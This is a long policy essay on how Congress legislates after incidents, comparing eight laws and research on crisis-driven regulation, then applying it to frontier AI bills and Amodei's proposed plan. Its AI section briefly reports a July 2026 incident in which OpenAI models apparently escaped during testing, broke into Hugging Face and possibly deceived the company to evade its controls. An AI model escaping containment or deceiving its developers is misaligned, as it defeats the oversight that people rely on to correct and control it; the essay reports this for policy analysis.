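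As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final text of the defence bill. Both chambers still had to pass it, and the president had to sign it. Congress has passed a defence authorisation every year for half a century.

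## Comparing the cases on content, durability and side effects

The table compares eight laws that Congress passed between 1988 and 2025, each after an incident. Times run from the incident to the president's signature.

| Law | Triggering incident | Time to enactment | Breadth | Delegation | First major change | Best-documented side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Privacy Protection Act (1988) | Article on Robert Bork's video rentals | 13 months | Targeted | None | 2013: Congress allows online consent | Class actions over tracking code on ordinary websites |
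| USA PATRIOT Act (2001) | Attacks of 11 September | 45 days | Omnibus, ten titles | Mainly rules for banks | 2006: Congress adds safeguards | Bulk collection of telephone records |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002) | Enron and WorldCom frauds | 8 months after Enron's bankruptcy, 5 weeks after the WorldCom news | Omnibus, eleven titles, nearly all on corporate fraud | Heavy, to the audit board and the SEC | 2007: the audit board eases the testing of controls | Evidence-tampering crime charged against Capitol rioters |
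| Dodd-Frank Act (2010) | Financial crisis of 2008 | 22 months after Lehman's failure | Omnibus, sixteen titles | Heavy, nearly 400 rules | 2014: Congress repeals most of the swaps rule | More violence and infant deaths near Congolese mines |
| Airline safety act (2010) | Colgan Air crash | 17 months | Targeted, many provisions | Heavy, to the FAA, with a fallback for the certificate rule | None to the 1,500-hour rule | Probably fewer pilots and higher starting pay |
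| FOSTA (2018) | Senate report on Backpage | 15 months | Targeted | None | 2023: a court narrows the new crime | Craigslist closes its personal ads |
| Aircraft certification act (2020) | Two 737 MAX crashes | 21 months after the second crash | Targeted, many provisions | Heavy, to the FAA | 2022: Congress changes the cockpit-alert deadline | Years of delay for two new MAX versions |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) | Fake nude images of schoolgirls | 19 months | Targeted | Little | None yet | None documented yet |

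A law's breadth did not determine how quickly it passed. The fastest law, the PATRIOT Act, and the slowest, Dodd-Frank, are both omnibus laws, and the five targeted laws took between 13 and 21 months.

All three omnibus laws had a major change within four to five years. For the targeted laws, the time to a major change ranged from two years for the 2020 aviation act to 24 for the Video Privacy Protection Act. A law with more parts gives its opponents more to change, so this difference doesn't mean that omnibus laws are more fragile. Suppose every provision had a 2 percent chance of changing in any year, independently of the others. A law with one provision would then have an 18 percent chance of some change within ten years, and a law with thirty would have a chance of more than 99 percent.

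Most of the side effects also came from a single section of the law involved. Being part of a larger bill probably helped some of those sections pass, since the Senate accepted the conflict minerals amendment to Dodd-Frank without a recorded vote. But FOSTA and the Video Privacy Protection Act passed as separate bills, and both still affected many businesses outside the trades they targeted.

Delegation made a clearer difference because it affected who later adjusted a law. Adjustments to Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank often came from an agency, while adjustments to the Video Privacy Protection Act and FOSTA, which delegate nothing, came mainly from the courts.

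These eight famous laws are a poor sample because people study them for having mattered a great deal or gone wrong. The table leaves out incidents that produced no law or a weaker one. For example, Congress refused President Clinton wider roving wiretaps after the Oklahoma City bombing, so a reader who saw only the PATRIOT Act would overestimate how reliably an attack leads to new surveillance powers. The table also leaves out little-noticed laws that passed inside spending bills. Targeted laws have fewer side effects than the table suggests if most of these work without trouble, and are less durable than they look if most go unenforced. The laws also differ in how long they have had to show problems, from a year and a half for the TAKE IT DOWN Act to 38 years for the Video Privacy Protection Act.

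### Romano's test of the iron law

Statistical studies avoid part of this problem by starting from someone else's list. The best known concerns Roberta Romano's "iron law of financial regulation", which holds that Congress always legislates after a financial crisis and that the new law adds to existing regulation. Romano argues, as in her case for sunset clauses, that such laws are hard to change later because Congress has little time to reopen old questions and firms that have paid to comply have less reason to seek repeal. Lloyd Blankfein, when he ran Goldman Sachs, said that burdensome regulation can act as "a bit of a moat" around the bank's business.

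Romano (2024), in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, tested the idea on 25 banking laws enacted between 1927 and 2010. She took them from a list by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, and left out laws that apply to all businesses, such as Sarbanes-Oxley. Economists identify three American banking crises in that period: the Great Depression (1929–33), the savings and loan crisis (1984–91), which centred on specialist mortgage lenders, and the global financial crisis (2007–10). Romano called a law crisis-driven if Congress passed it during one of these crises or within two years of its end. Congress passed ten laws in the 21 years that met this definition and fifteen in the other 63, so it passed major banking laws about twice as often during and just after crises as at other times.

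Romano then counted the words in each statute that usually bind someone ("shall", "must", "may not", "prohibited" and "required") and those that introduce conditions, such as "if", "except", "unless" and "notwithstanding". She used the number of conditional words as a measure of complexity, because the reader has to decide whether each condition applies. For 20 of the laws, she could also calculate how much authority they delegated to agencies, after allowing for the limits they placed on it.

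| Average per law | Crisis-driven | Other | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding words | 1,220 | 339 | 3.6 |
| Conditional words | 612 | 218 | 2.8 |
| Delegation score (maximum 1) | 0.34 | 0.18 | 1.9 |

The differences in wording are statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level only because Romano used one-sided tests, which count differences in just the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would give p-values of about 0.07 and 0.09. The evidence is stronger in a regression that controls for the year of enactment, in which crisis-driven laws had about 860 more binding words than the rest.

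Both counts are totals, so longer laws tend to have higher counts of both. The crisis-driven laws had about 50 conditional words for every 100 binding words, compared with 64 in the other laws. They may therefore differ mainly in length, and one law as long as Dodd-Frank can raise the average of ten considerably.

The difference in delegation was not significant. Romano had considered whether legislators make up for their ignorance after a crisis by leaving more decisions to agencies, which would make crisis laws look better. She found no clear sign of it, though 20 laws are too few to rule it out.

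### The weak effect of the savings and loan crisis

Romano also counted binding words in federal banking regulations for every year from 1915 to 2015. Each crisis period in her figures runs from the start of the crisis until two years after the last law it produced.

| Period | Growth in binding words per year |
|---|---|
| Great Depression and after (1929–37) | 12.0% |
| "Long Great Society", no banking crisis (1961–76) | 10.3% |
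| Years before the savings and loan crisis (1977–83) | 3.4% |
| Savings and loan crisis and after (1984–95) | 2.4% |
| Global financial crisis and after (2007–12) | 10.8% |

Regulation grew more slowly during the savings and loan crisis than in the calm years just before it, even though more than 2,000 institutions failed, compared with fewer than 500 in the global financial crisis. Congress responded to the savings and loan crisis with six of the ten crisis-driven laws in the sample. The evidence for a surge in regulation therefore comes mainly from the other two crises and the four laws that followed them.

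Romano offers several explanations but finds none fully satisfactory. The savings and loan failures were concentrated in a few regions, the recession of those years was short, and the stock market did not crash. The first five of the six laws passed under a Republican president and a Democratic Congress, whereas Democrats controlled both branches in the 1930s and in 2010. Weak delegation can't be the reason, because the savings and loan laws scored higher on delegation than the two laws of 2008 and 2010.

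Another difficulty is that banking regulation grew almost as fast from 1961 to 1976 as it did after 2007, although Congress passed only one major banking law in that earlier period. Romano attributes this to a general rise in regulation, and when she controls for the long-term trend, the crisis periods still stand out.

Romano tied the growth to particular laws by comparing the regulations just before each law with those one year after it, leaving out laws too close together to separate. The number of binding words grew by 17 percent after crisis-driven laws and 3 percent after others. The comparison covers only six crisis-driven laws. The difference is no longer significant when measured in added words instead of percentages, and Romano says she cannot fully explain why.

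All of these tests compare crisis laws with non-crisis laws, not omnibus laws with targeted ones. Each of Romano's groups contains both kinds. The crisis-driven group includes Dodd-Frank and a 1993 act that mainly extended funding for the agency closing failed savings institutions. The other group includes a broad overhaul of financial services in 1999 and a narrow act on clearing cheques. Even if crises lead to more regulation, it doesn't follow that Congress would do better to respond to a crisis with several small laws than with one large one.

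### How far crises drive financial law

In *Financial Crises and Legislation*, Conti-Brown and Ohlrogge (2022) examined a stronger claim, that Congress passes major financial laws only when a crisis arises. They measured each law's importance by its citations, much as search engines rank web pages. The claim fitted securities laws well but banking laws much less well. They concluded that reformers should not wait for a crisis before trying to change banking law.

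Romano answered that Conti-Brown and Ohlrogge's list of laws was unsuitable for testing the iron law and used the FDIC's list instead. But 15 of the 25 laws on the FDIC's list were not crisis-driven, which supports much of their point about banking. The two positions are closer than they sound. Under the iron law, lawmakers always respond to a crisis, but they can also legislate in calm times, though Romano thinks nobody can predict when they will. Conti-Brown and Ohlrogge show that a theory of crises leaves out a large part of banking law.

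The economist Francesco Trebbi (2024) raised different objections to Romano's paper at the Hoover Institution, in *Discussion of "Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?"* He thought her evidence pointed in the right direction but was not conclusive. If currency and inflation crises count too, the United States had 12 episodes between 1915 and 2016, covering about one year in three, and it becomes hard to say which crisis a law responded to. He also noted that people learn from a crisis, so the rules that follow may be complex because legislators have learned that the problem is complex. To show that a rule was unsuitable, a researcher would have to work out what a suitable one would have looked like.

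His most serious objection is that word counts cannot distinguish regulation from deregulation. For the oil and gas industry, he compared a text-based measure with an index of company spending on compliance staff, and the text-based measure missed the deregulation of 2005. He acknowledged that word counts sometimes work, as they did for hospitals after the Affordable Care Act of 2010. Sarbanes-Oxley shows why they often don't. When Congress exempted newly public companies from the audit of their controls, it made the law more "complex" by adding conditions, but the companies had less to do.

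Romano partly answers this in her paper. An earlier study found that the text-based measure and the compliance index generally move together, and the index cannot be extended back to the 1920s. She also concedes that the iron law does not imply that the added regulation was a mistake, although critics of crisis legislation often cite it as if it did. Her counts are reasonable evidence that banking rules become longer after a severe crisis, but weak evidence that they become stricter and no evidence that they are worse.

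### Coffee's opposing theory

John Coffee, who objected to Romano's sunset reviews, thinks the main danger is that reforms will not last. *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Coffee 2012) starts from the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a latent group, a large number of people who share an interest but are too scattered to organise. Investors are such a group, and financial firms normally out-lobby them. A crisis changes this for a while by encouraging politicians to organise investors and pass a law. When attention fades, industry recovers its influence. Agencies then write the rules half-heartedly and enforce them weakly, and Congress later cuts back the law. Coffee calls this rise and fall the "Regulatory Sine Curve".

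Rules against systemic risk, the danger that one firm's failure will bring down others, are especially vulnerable to being weakened. Pension funds and unions usually speak for investors, but here they may side with the banks because safer banking can mean less lending and fewer jobs. Coffee accepts that reform laws contain flaws but says legislators and regulators usually remove them quickly once industry regains its influence. If he is right, reformers should put as much as they can into a statute while the public is paying attention, because industry will get another chance to correct the law and investors may not.

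*Regulating in the Light* (Taub, 2014) gives examples from Dodd-Frank. The House bill would have made large banks pay in advance into a fund for winding up failed firms. After heavy lobbying, the final act instead had the Treasury lend the money and let the surviving banks repay any shortfall years later. In 2014 regulators found the "living wills" of eleven of the largest banks deficient, but did not use their power to make the banks sell assets. Like McDonnell, Taub wants Congress to review a crisis law while it stays in force, through "sunlight hearings" where the campaigners who pushed for the law would testify alongside the industry.

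Romano rejects the sine curve because her word counts of banking regulation rise almost without interruption. The largest dip came in the late 1990s, and the total passed its old peak within three years of the low point. But Coffee's argument is about enforcement and exemptions, which word counts hardly capture. They would not show the recent decline of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, because its statutory powers did not change. Mahmood (2025) built a different index from newspaper coverage of bank regulation between 1926 and 2023, which does show deregulation. Bank lending and share prices tended to rise soon after deregulation, and crises became more likely later.

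Coffee's theory has exceptions too. *After Dodd-Frank* (Ziegler and Woolley, 2015) found that when agencies wrote the rules on derivatives and financial stability, small reform groups allied with others and kept the industry from dominating as it had after earlier reforms. Outside finance, the 1,500-hour rule for airline pilots has lasted, but its supporters include a pilots' union, so they were never a latent group. Erosion therefore seems to depend on whether a rule's beneficiaries are organised.

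### What makes statutes last

Political scientists have studied how long laws last, mostly without asking whether a law followed an incident. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) tracked federal programmes and found that Congress often restructured or ended them. Eric Patashnik, who studies what happens to reforms, told the Niskanen Center in an interview that the book found a 4 to 5 percent chance that a programme would end or change substantially in each of its first ten years. Over the decade, the chance adds up to between a third and two-fifths. Given these rates, major changes to all three omnibus laws within five years look less remarkable.

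Changes in party control account for part of the risk. Berry and colleagues argue that Congress is most likely to end or cut a programme when its partisan make-up differs greatly from that of the Congress that created it. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) reach a similar conclusion about outright repeal in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, which focuses on the strength of the majority party. They searched old newspapers and reference books for major repeals between 1877 and 2012 because no government publication lists them, as they explain in LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015). According to their summary for LSE, repeals were most frequent when the majority was united and had just come to power after a long time in the minority, as the Republicans had in 1994.

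Unity matters because repeal is hard even for a party that campaigns on it. According to the description of the book *Congress in Reverse*, Republicans held more than fifty symbolic votes against the Affordable Care Act, then failed to repeal most of it when they controlled Congress and the presidency in 2017. Dodd-Frank, which also passed in 2010 with very little Republican support, lost some parts but survived as a whole. One reason, according to Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008), which Romano cites, is that a law creates groups that benefit from it, and these groups can block its revision once they organise.

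The conditions under which a law passes also affect its durability. *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) found that Congress is more likely to amend a significant law if it passed under divided government or when the House and Senate were further apart ideologically. This goes against the common belief that broad support protects a law from change. In the paper's account, a strong and united coalition can write the law it wants and protect it from later changes, while a diverse coalition passes a compromise that is easier to undo.

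The eight laws fit this finding fairly well. Congress later made significant changes to all four that passed under divided government: the Video Privacy Protection Act, the PATRIOT Act, Sarbanes-Oxley and the 2020 aviation act. Of the four that passed when one party controlled Congress and the presidency, it has significantly changed only Dodd-Frank. But FOSTA and the TAKE IT DOWN Act are recent, and nearly every member voted for them, so party control is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

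A study of state referendums deals with the missing failures more directly by including proposals that lost. *How long do policy changes matter*, an economist's summary of the research, describes more than 800 proposals since 1900 that passed or failed by less than 2.5 percentage points. Proposals that barely pass should resemble those that barely fail, so later differences between them are probably due to the vote itself. A century later, just under 80 percent of the proposals that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that narrowly failed. The effect of the vote lasted as long for policies with small impacts as for those with large ones, but it was weaker for proposals that had received more news coverage beforehand.

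That last result could matter for laws passed after an incident, which usually get a lot of coverage, but it doesn't apply directly to Congress. In the study's smaller sample of federal legislation, bills that failed often passed later in a weaker form, which a yes-or-no referendum does not allow.

The closest evidence on breadth is Whyman's (2016) dissertation, *The roots of legislative durability*, which traces all 268,935 provisions of federal law passed between 1789 and 2012. The most durable provisions had been deliberated at length, usually in several committees of each chamber, and were voted on before the last moments of a session. Durable laws also tended to pass under open rules, which let members offer amendments, and to exclude provisions unrelated to their subject. A broad law is therefore not necessarily fragile. A package that several committees have worked on shares one feature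 of durable laws, while a bill loaded with unrelated riders at the end of a session lacks at least two. These findings are correlations, and Congress may deliberate longest over the measures it already expects to keep.

Romano's follow-up paper, *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, reports that the House often passed post-crisis banking laws on party-line votes, under rules that could block amendments, and that many had no legislative hearing. Other important banking laws usually reached the House floor under open rules or by unanimous agreement. Whyman's evidence implies that laws passed this way should be easier to undo, but under the iron law they persist. Both can be true if Congress and the agencies keep replacing individual provisions while the total amount of regulation grows.

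## Applying the comparison to frontier AI legislation

California and New York legislators passed frontier AI bills in 2024 and 2025, before any accident or scandal dominated the debate. Their bills show what legislators write without a triggering incident. Federal drafters have since copied much of the text.

### State laws written without an incident

California's SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state attorney general could have sued a developer that failed to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the most expensive models, when smaller specialised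 ones could be just as dangerous, and that its rules did not depend on how and where a model was used.

Newsom then commissioned the expert report by Bommasani and colleagues, who published a draft in March 2025, took comments and published the final version in June. They advised legislators to accept modelling and historical comparison as evidence instead of waiting for observed harm, because early choices about a technology are hard to reverse. That September Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53.

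California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026). It has been in force since 1 January 2026. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects whistleblowers but leaves out SB 1047's audits, shutdown requirement and duty of reasonable care. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires a similar framework and gives developers 72 hours to report. Its fines reach $3 million for repeat violations, compared with $1 million in California, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. An Illinois bill of 2026, SB 315, brought back yearly outside audits.

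Coffee's theory would attribute the weaker second bill to industry influence, which is greatest when the public is not paying attention. But legislators also had expert advice by then, and disclosure is a sensible first step for a state that knows little about what companies are doing. One pair of bills is not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was an early test of the California law and exposed a weakness. The state laws generally count an event as a critical safety incident only if it causes actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss. The break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI may have had to report it only if its models had deceived the company to evade its controls. Although the California law was written in a calm period, the vetoed SB 1047 came closer to covering such a case. Its definition of an incident included a model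 acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of a catastrophe.

Companies can also comply with a disclosure law without revealing much. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a framework for SB 53 and kept a separate voluntary safety policy. Lawyers word a binding document more cautiously than a voluntary one, so having two need not be evasion. But the framework the public can enforce may not be the document that guides the company's decisions.

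### Covering the last incident or a capability

A drafter who writes a law after an incident has facts to work with. The 737 MAX inquiry found documents about hidden software, and nobody could dismiss the resulting rules as a response to a hypothetical danger. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay from the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that restrictions based on anticipated harm need stronger justification than those based on harm that has already happened.

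The next incident may differ from the last. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of pandemic influenza, which headed Britain's register of national risks from 2008 to 2020. The plans for it did not allow for people without symptoms spreading the disease, which happened with COVID-19. Even a bill promoted by citing a particular incident can fail to cover it, as the Kill Switch Act might because it excludes tests.

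A law can instead cover any model that can do something dangerous, such as help design a biological weapon, whether or not anyone has used it that way. Someone then has to measure that ability, but Mengesha and colleagues note that developers publish quite different thresholds for dangerous capabilities and that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm when a model has crossed one. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) write in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that models do much better on tasks with easily checked answers than on open-ended ones. A regulator and a developer could therefore look at the same test results and disagree about what the model can do outside the test. These problems are one reason most bills use computing power or money as a substitute.

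Drafters could define duties by capability and then check the wording against past and invented incidents. They could build the invented ones as Mengesha and colleagues do, by asking three yes-or-no questions about each type of threat, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and writing a scenario for each of the eight combinations of answers. A legislative lawyer who checked the Kill Switch Act against a scenario in which an unreleased model escapes during a test would have seen the problem before July.

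### Thresholds and the falling cost of AI

Suppose that the cost of training a model with a given capability falls threefold a year. A model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $33 million after one year and $11 million after two. A law that covered only models costing more than $100 million would not cover these later versions. If a model costs $1 billion to train today, the cost of training an equally capable one would fall below the threshold in about 25 months.

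Measured rates are close to this. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or fell 2.8-fold each year. Their range is wide, from 5 to 14 months. After two years, the $100 million model would need $30 million of computing at the slow end and less than $4 million at the fast end. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a post by onepercentrule, cites research finding that the cost of a top model fell by 90% between 2020 and 2022, slightly more than threefold a year. The current rate may be higher. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer.

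A threshold set in dollars loses coverage faster than one set in computing operations. Better algorithms weaken both by reducing the number of operations a developer needs, but cheaper chips weaken only the dollar threshold, because they lower the price of each operation.

The leading companies spend far more than $100 million, so their newest models will probably stay above a fixed threshold. Such a threshold is therefore tolerable for dangers that arise only at the frontier, such as a model that can improve its successors without human help. It works badly for biological weapons, because a cheap model that can help build them is as dangerous as an expensive one.

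An agency could lower the threshold as costs fall. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the computing threshold from 2027. SB 53 and the June draft of the Great American AI Act require only yearly recommendations, and the draft's would not have had to start until January 2028. If costs fall by two-thirds each year, a capability that cost $100 million when the sponsors released the draft would cost about $18 million by then.

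Delegation also lets an agency loosen a rule, as the SEC did when it exempted more companies from section 404(b). Lowering the threshold brings in smaller companies, for which fixed costs are a heavier burden. Congress could address the first problem by having the statute lower the threshold by a set fraction each year unless the agency publishes its reasons for keeping it. Lighter duties for the newly covered companies would ease the second.

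### Acting at once or in stages

In September 2026 Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI legislation can't be rushed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* The earlier cases partly support him. The House settled on 1,500 flight hours before investigators had finished their report, and the Senate banned executive loans without debating the ban. But Congress was not acting hastily that autumn, since it had several finished bills and had held no vote on the main ones, with one week left before the House's election recess.

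Legislating in stages would address part of Johnson's concern. Congress could require incident reports and independent investigations now, then use the results to write rules on testing and containment. The reports would show which failures are common, and reporting costs companies little. Zhang and colleagues describe one existing model for the details, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code gives developers two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and it does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

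Limited agency capacity is another reason to proceed in stages. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a developer's proposal that would require CAISI, the Commerce Department's evaluation office, to test each frontier model before release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company that built the model could release it anyway. Such a rule restrains companies only to the extent that CAISI has enough staff to finish its tests on time, so hiring has to come first.

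There is also a political reason to start small. President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat in the new Congress voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and 30 to 40 Republican representatives. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin suggests that incident reporting, whistleblower protection and kill switches might attract majorities that large. He also lists a requirement that companies secure their models against theft.

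The second stage may never come, because if Coffee is right, industry will have recovered its influence by the time the reports are in. A single statute could reduce this risk by including every stage. Reporting would start at once, and stricter duties would follow on fixed dates even if the agency had not finished its rules. The 2010 aviation act used such a fallback for pilots' certificates. A single statute would commit Congress to duties before it had seen the evidence, but Congress could amend them, and those who wanted weaker duties would have to get a new bill passed.

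The campaign group Irreplaceable would halt frontier development first and legislate afterwards. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told the AP that a halt would give Congress time to write good legislation (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). This would relieve the time pressure on Congress, but a halt is much harder to pass than any of the measures Congress could write during it.

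### Expiry and review dates

The Utah state representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, objected to a three-year block on state laws because he thought it would stop states from responding to new risks. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told a panel in December, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The three-year block was in the June draft, not the FRONTIER Act.

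His remark supports frequent reviews of any AI law. If training costs fall threefold each year, a model that cost $100 million to train when a law passed would cost less than $4 million to train three years later. An expiry date would force Congress to review the law, as the PATRIOT Act's expiry dates did in 2006.

But an expiry date lets a minority or a president end a law that most legislators support, as happened to section 215 in 2020. Companies might resist building a testing programme for a duty that could lapse in three years. Reviews help only if legislators have the facts, and in this field private companies hold most of them.

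Different parts of an AI law need different expiration or review dates. There is a good case for letting emergency powers over models and limits on state law expire, because they are the parts most easily misused or outdated. Reporting and audit duties could continue by default, as McDonnell recommended for financial rules, with an expert review every year or so. If the limits on states expired while the federal duties continued, states could act again and the public would keep its federal protection. Companies would dislike this because they would keep the duties but lose the limits on state law they had received in exchange.

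### Preparing text before the next incident

Sponsors will use whatever bill text exists when the next incident occurs, as Lieu did in July. Drafting bills before then gives committees time to hold hearings on them and critics time to find the gaps.

The risk is that bill text will come from whoever can afford to prepare it. In September 2026 the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the offices had wanted to see its ideas in bill form. The draft would have let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a dangerous model with insufficient safeguards, and it would have preempted some state law. Cimino said preemption was acceptable only in return for a strong federal standard and promised to revise the clause. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was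 Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz replied that the standard was not strong and that offering such weak terms as a starting point was itself a bad sign. If legislators had competing drafts from states, universities and public-interest groups, they would depend less on any company's version.

A prepared bill is also of little use if the government doesn't know who would carry it out. Mengesha and colleagues propose listing what a government must be able to do in a crisis, such as shutting off a model's access to rented computers, and checking the list against many scenarios. In a small pilot, they rated 13 of 65 capabilities. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13, so lacking just one could make the whole response fail. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries were useful under nearly every strategy they considered. These results are tentative because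 at most two people rated each capability.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes extending the planning to companies. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, and AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would then look for plans that conflict or leave gaps. A company might have to post a bond, which it would forfeit if it failed to act as promised. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face could have used such a plan to find out whom to call. However, companies have commercial reasons to keep their plans vague, and the authority would need enough expertise to notice.

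China has already done some of this work. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to Zhang and colleagues, and official guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. So far, however, most of China's rules concern content and ordinary security rather than catastrophes.

### Amodei's plan and its critics

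On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a bill that would go much further than SB 53. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles. Stanton (2026) describes them in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
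- Government agencies or licensed organisations would test each model, and the government could block its training, internal use or release, under a defined procedure.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A much more capable model could not help develop its successors until a waiting period had passed. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*.
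- The law would moderate the pace of progress across the industry. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

The plan is a targeted law, but a far-reaching one, since it would let the government stop a company's main product. Amodei wants federal law mainly to set a minimum standard, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

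David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to keep out rivals. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that the rules impose fixed costs, which a big laboratory can absorb but the makers of many small custom models cannot. His argument is sound, and section 404(b) had this effect on small public companies. If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would take 10 percent of revenue at a company with annual revenue of $50 million, but 0.1 percent at one with $5 billion.

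Whether the objection applies depends on the thresholds. Amodei's principles concern frontier models, and the FRONTIER Act would require continuous assessment only of the very largest companies. Sacks's concern would become more serious if an agency lowered the thresholds to keep up with falling costs. A shortage of assessors could also harm competition. In *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the commentator amuseonx compares such a shortage to a city where three firms inspect every bridge and each appointment takes nine months, so the delay works like a ban.

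Sacks had made a different argument in September, in a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He said that Anthropic and OpenAI lead the field and could slow down without anyone's permission, and that the risk of product-liability suits already gave them reason to be careful. Amodei answers that one company's defection would be enough to endanger the public. Anthropic voluntarily delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but it waits only 14 days before letting a new model work on AI research, a much shorter period than the one Amodei wants Congress to impose on everyone.

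President Trump's objection conflicts with Sacks's, because the same rules can't both ruin the leading companies and entrench them. Trump wrote in September that strong regulation would drive those companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He has preferred a voluntary accord, signed that month by the heads of the main AI companies, that relies largely on internal and external auditors.

Other critics think the plan does too little. Representative Greg Casar responded that Congress must ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Mowshowitz supports much of the plan but doubts that risk reports and audits would restrain a company determined to game them. He asks who would judge whether a report was good enough. The power to block a model, which Amodei proposes, would partly address this concern, but only if the testers can show that the model is dangerous.

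### The case for resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan instead expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore see aligning the models as only one defence among many, and consider society's resilience the most neglected. RAND (2026), a research organisation, also wants the central goal of AI policy to be resilience, meaning the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover.

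*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues against relying on controls over models. Nuclear non-proliferation was partly enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent, and rivals can match a frontier model within months. Restrictions would gain little time and would have to become steadily harsher, extending to downloadable models and perhaps to the movement of researchers. They would also burden companies for what malicious users do.

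This argument is strong for misuse but weaker for loss of control. The July break-in had no malicious user, and the restrictions would have fallen on the company whose models caused the harm. Amodei's plan would also go through normal government, because Congress would pass it and set the procedure for blocking a model. The plan therefore lacks one of the essay's marks of an extraordinary intervention, which is bypassing normal government.

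A federal programme to make hospitals, power grids, banks and vaccine makers more resilient would also require a different kind of statute, probably an omnibus law or a series of riders, because these sectors come under different committees and agencies. Krutz's work suggests that such a package could win votes by offering something to many members of Congress. But no single incident creates a demand for it, and the essay concedes that governments find it easier to justify acting against AI companies than reforming society at large.

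### Where AI may depart from the earlier cases

The five targeted laws in the comparison took between 13 and 21 months to pass. If the cost of a given AI capability fell threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of three to seven in that time. Congress could therefore respond quickly by its own standards and still pass a law written for models that were no longer the most dangerous. Members of the December panel doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

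The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories, few enough that it suggests the government could assess them itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new market of private assessors. The small number also makes a law's effects harder to judge. Researchers could study the debit-fee cap by comparing banks above and below the size limit, but with all five AI companies covered, they would have no comparison group.

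Most of the evidence is also private. AI has no independent accident investigator like the NTSB, and the public learned how OpenAI's models had escaped because OpenAI disclosed it. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, but outsiders can't check this. Legislators who voted on AI rules without such information would be in much the same position as those who renewed section 215 without knowing about the telephone records.

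The most serious difference is that every law in the comparison followed a harm that left Congress able to investigate and legislate, and an AI disaster might not. Mengesha argues that the rules for nuclear safety and pandemics developed through decades of practice, and that AI incidents may be too severe and leave too little time to respond for this kind of learning. Institutions would then have to be ready before the incident that would normally lead to their creation.

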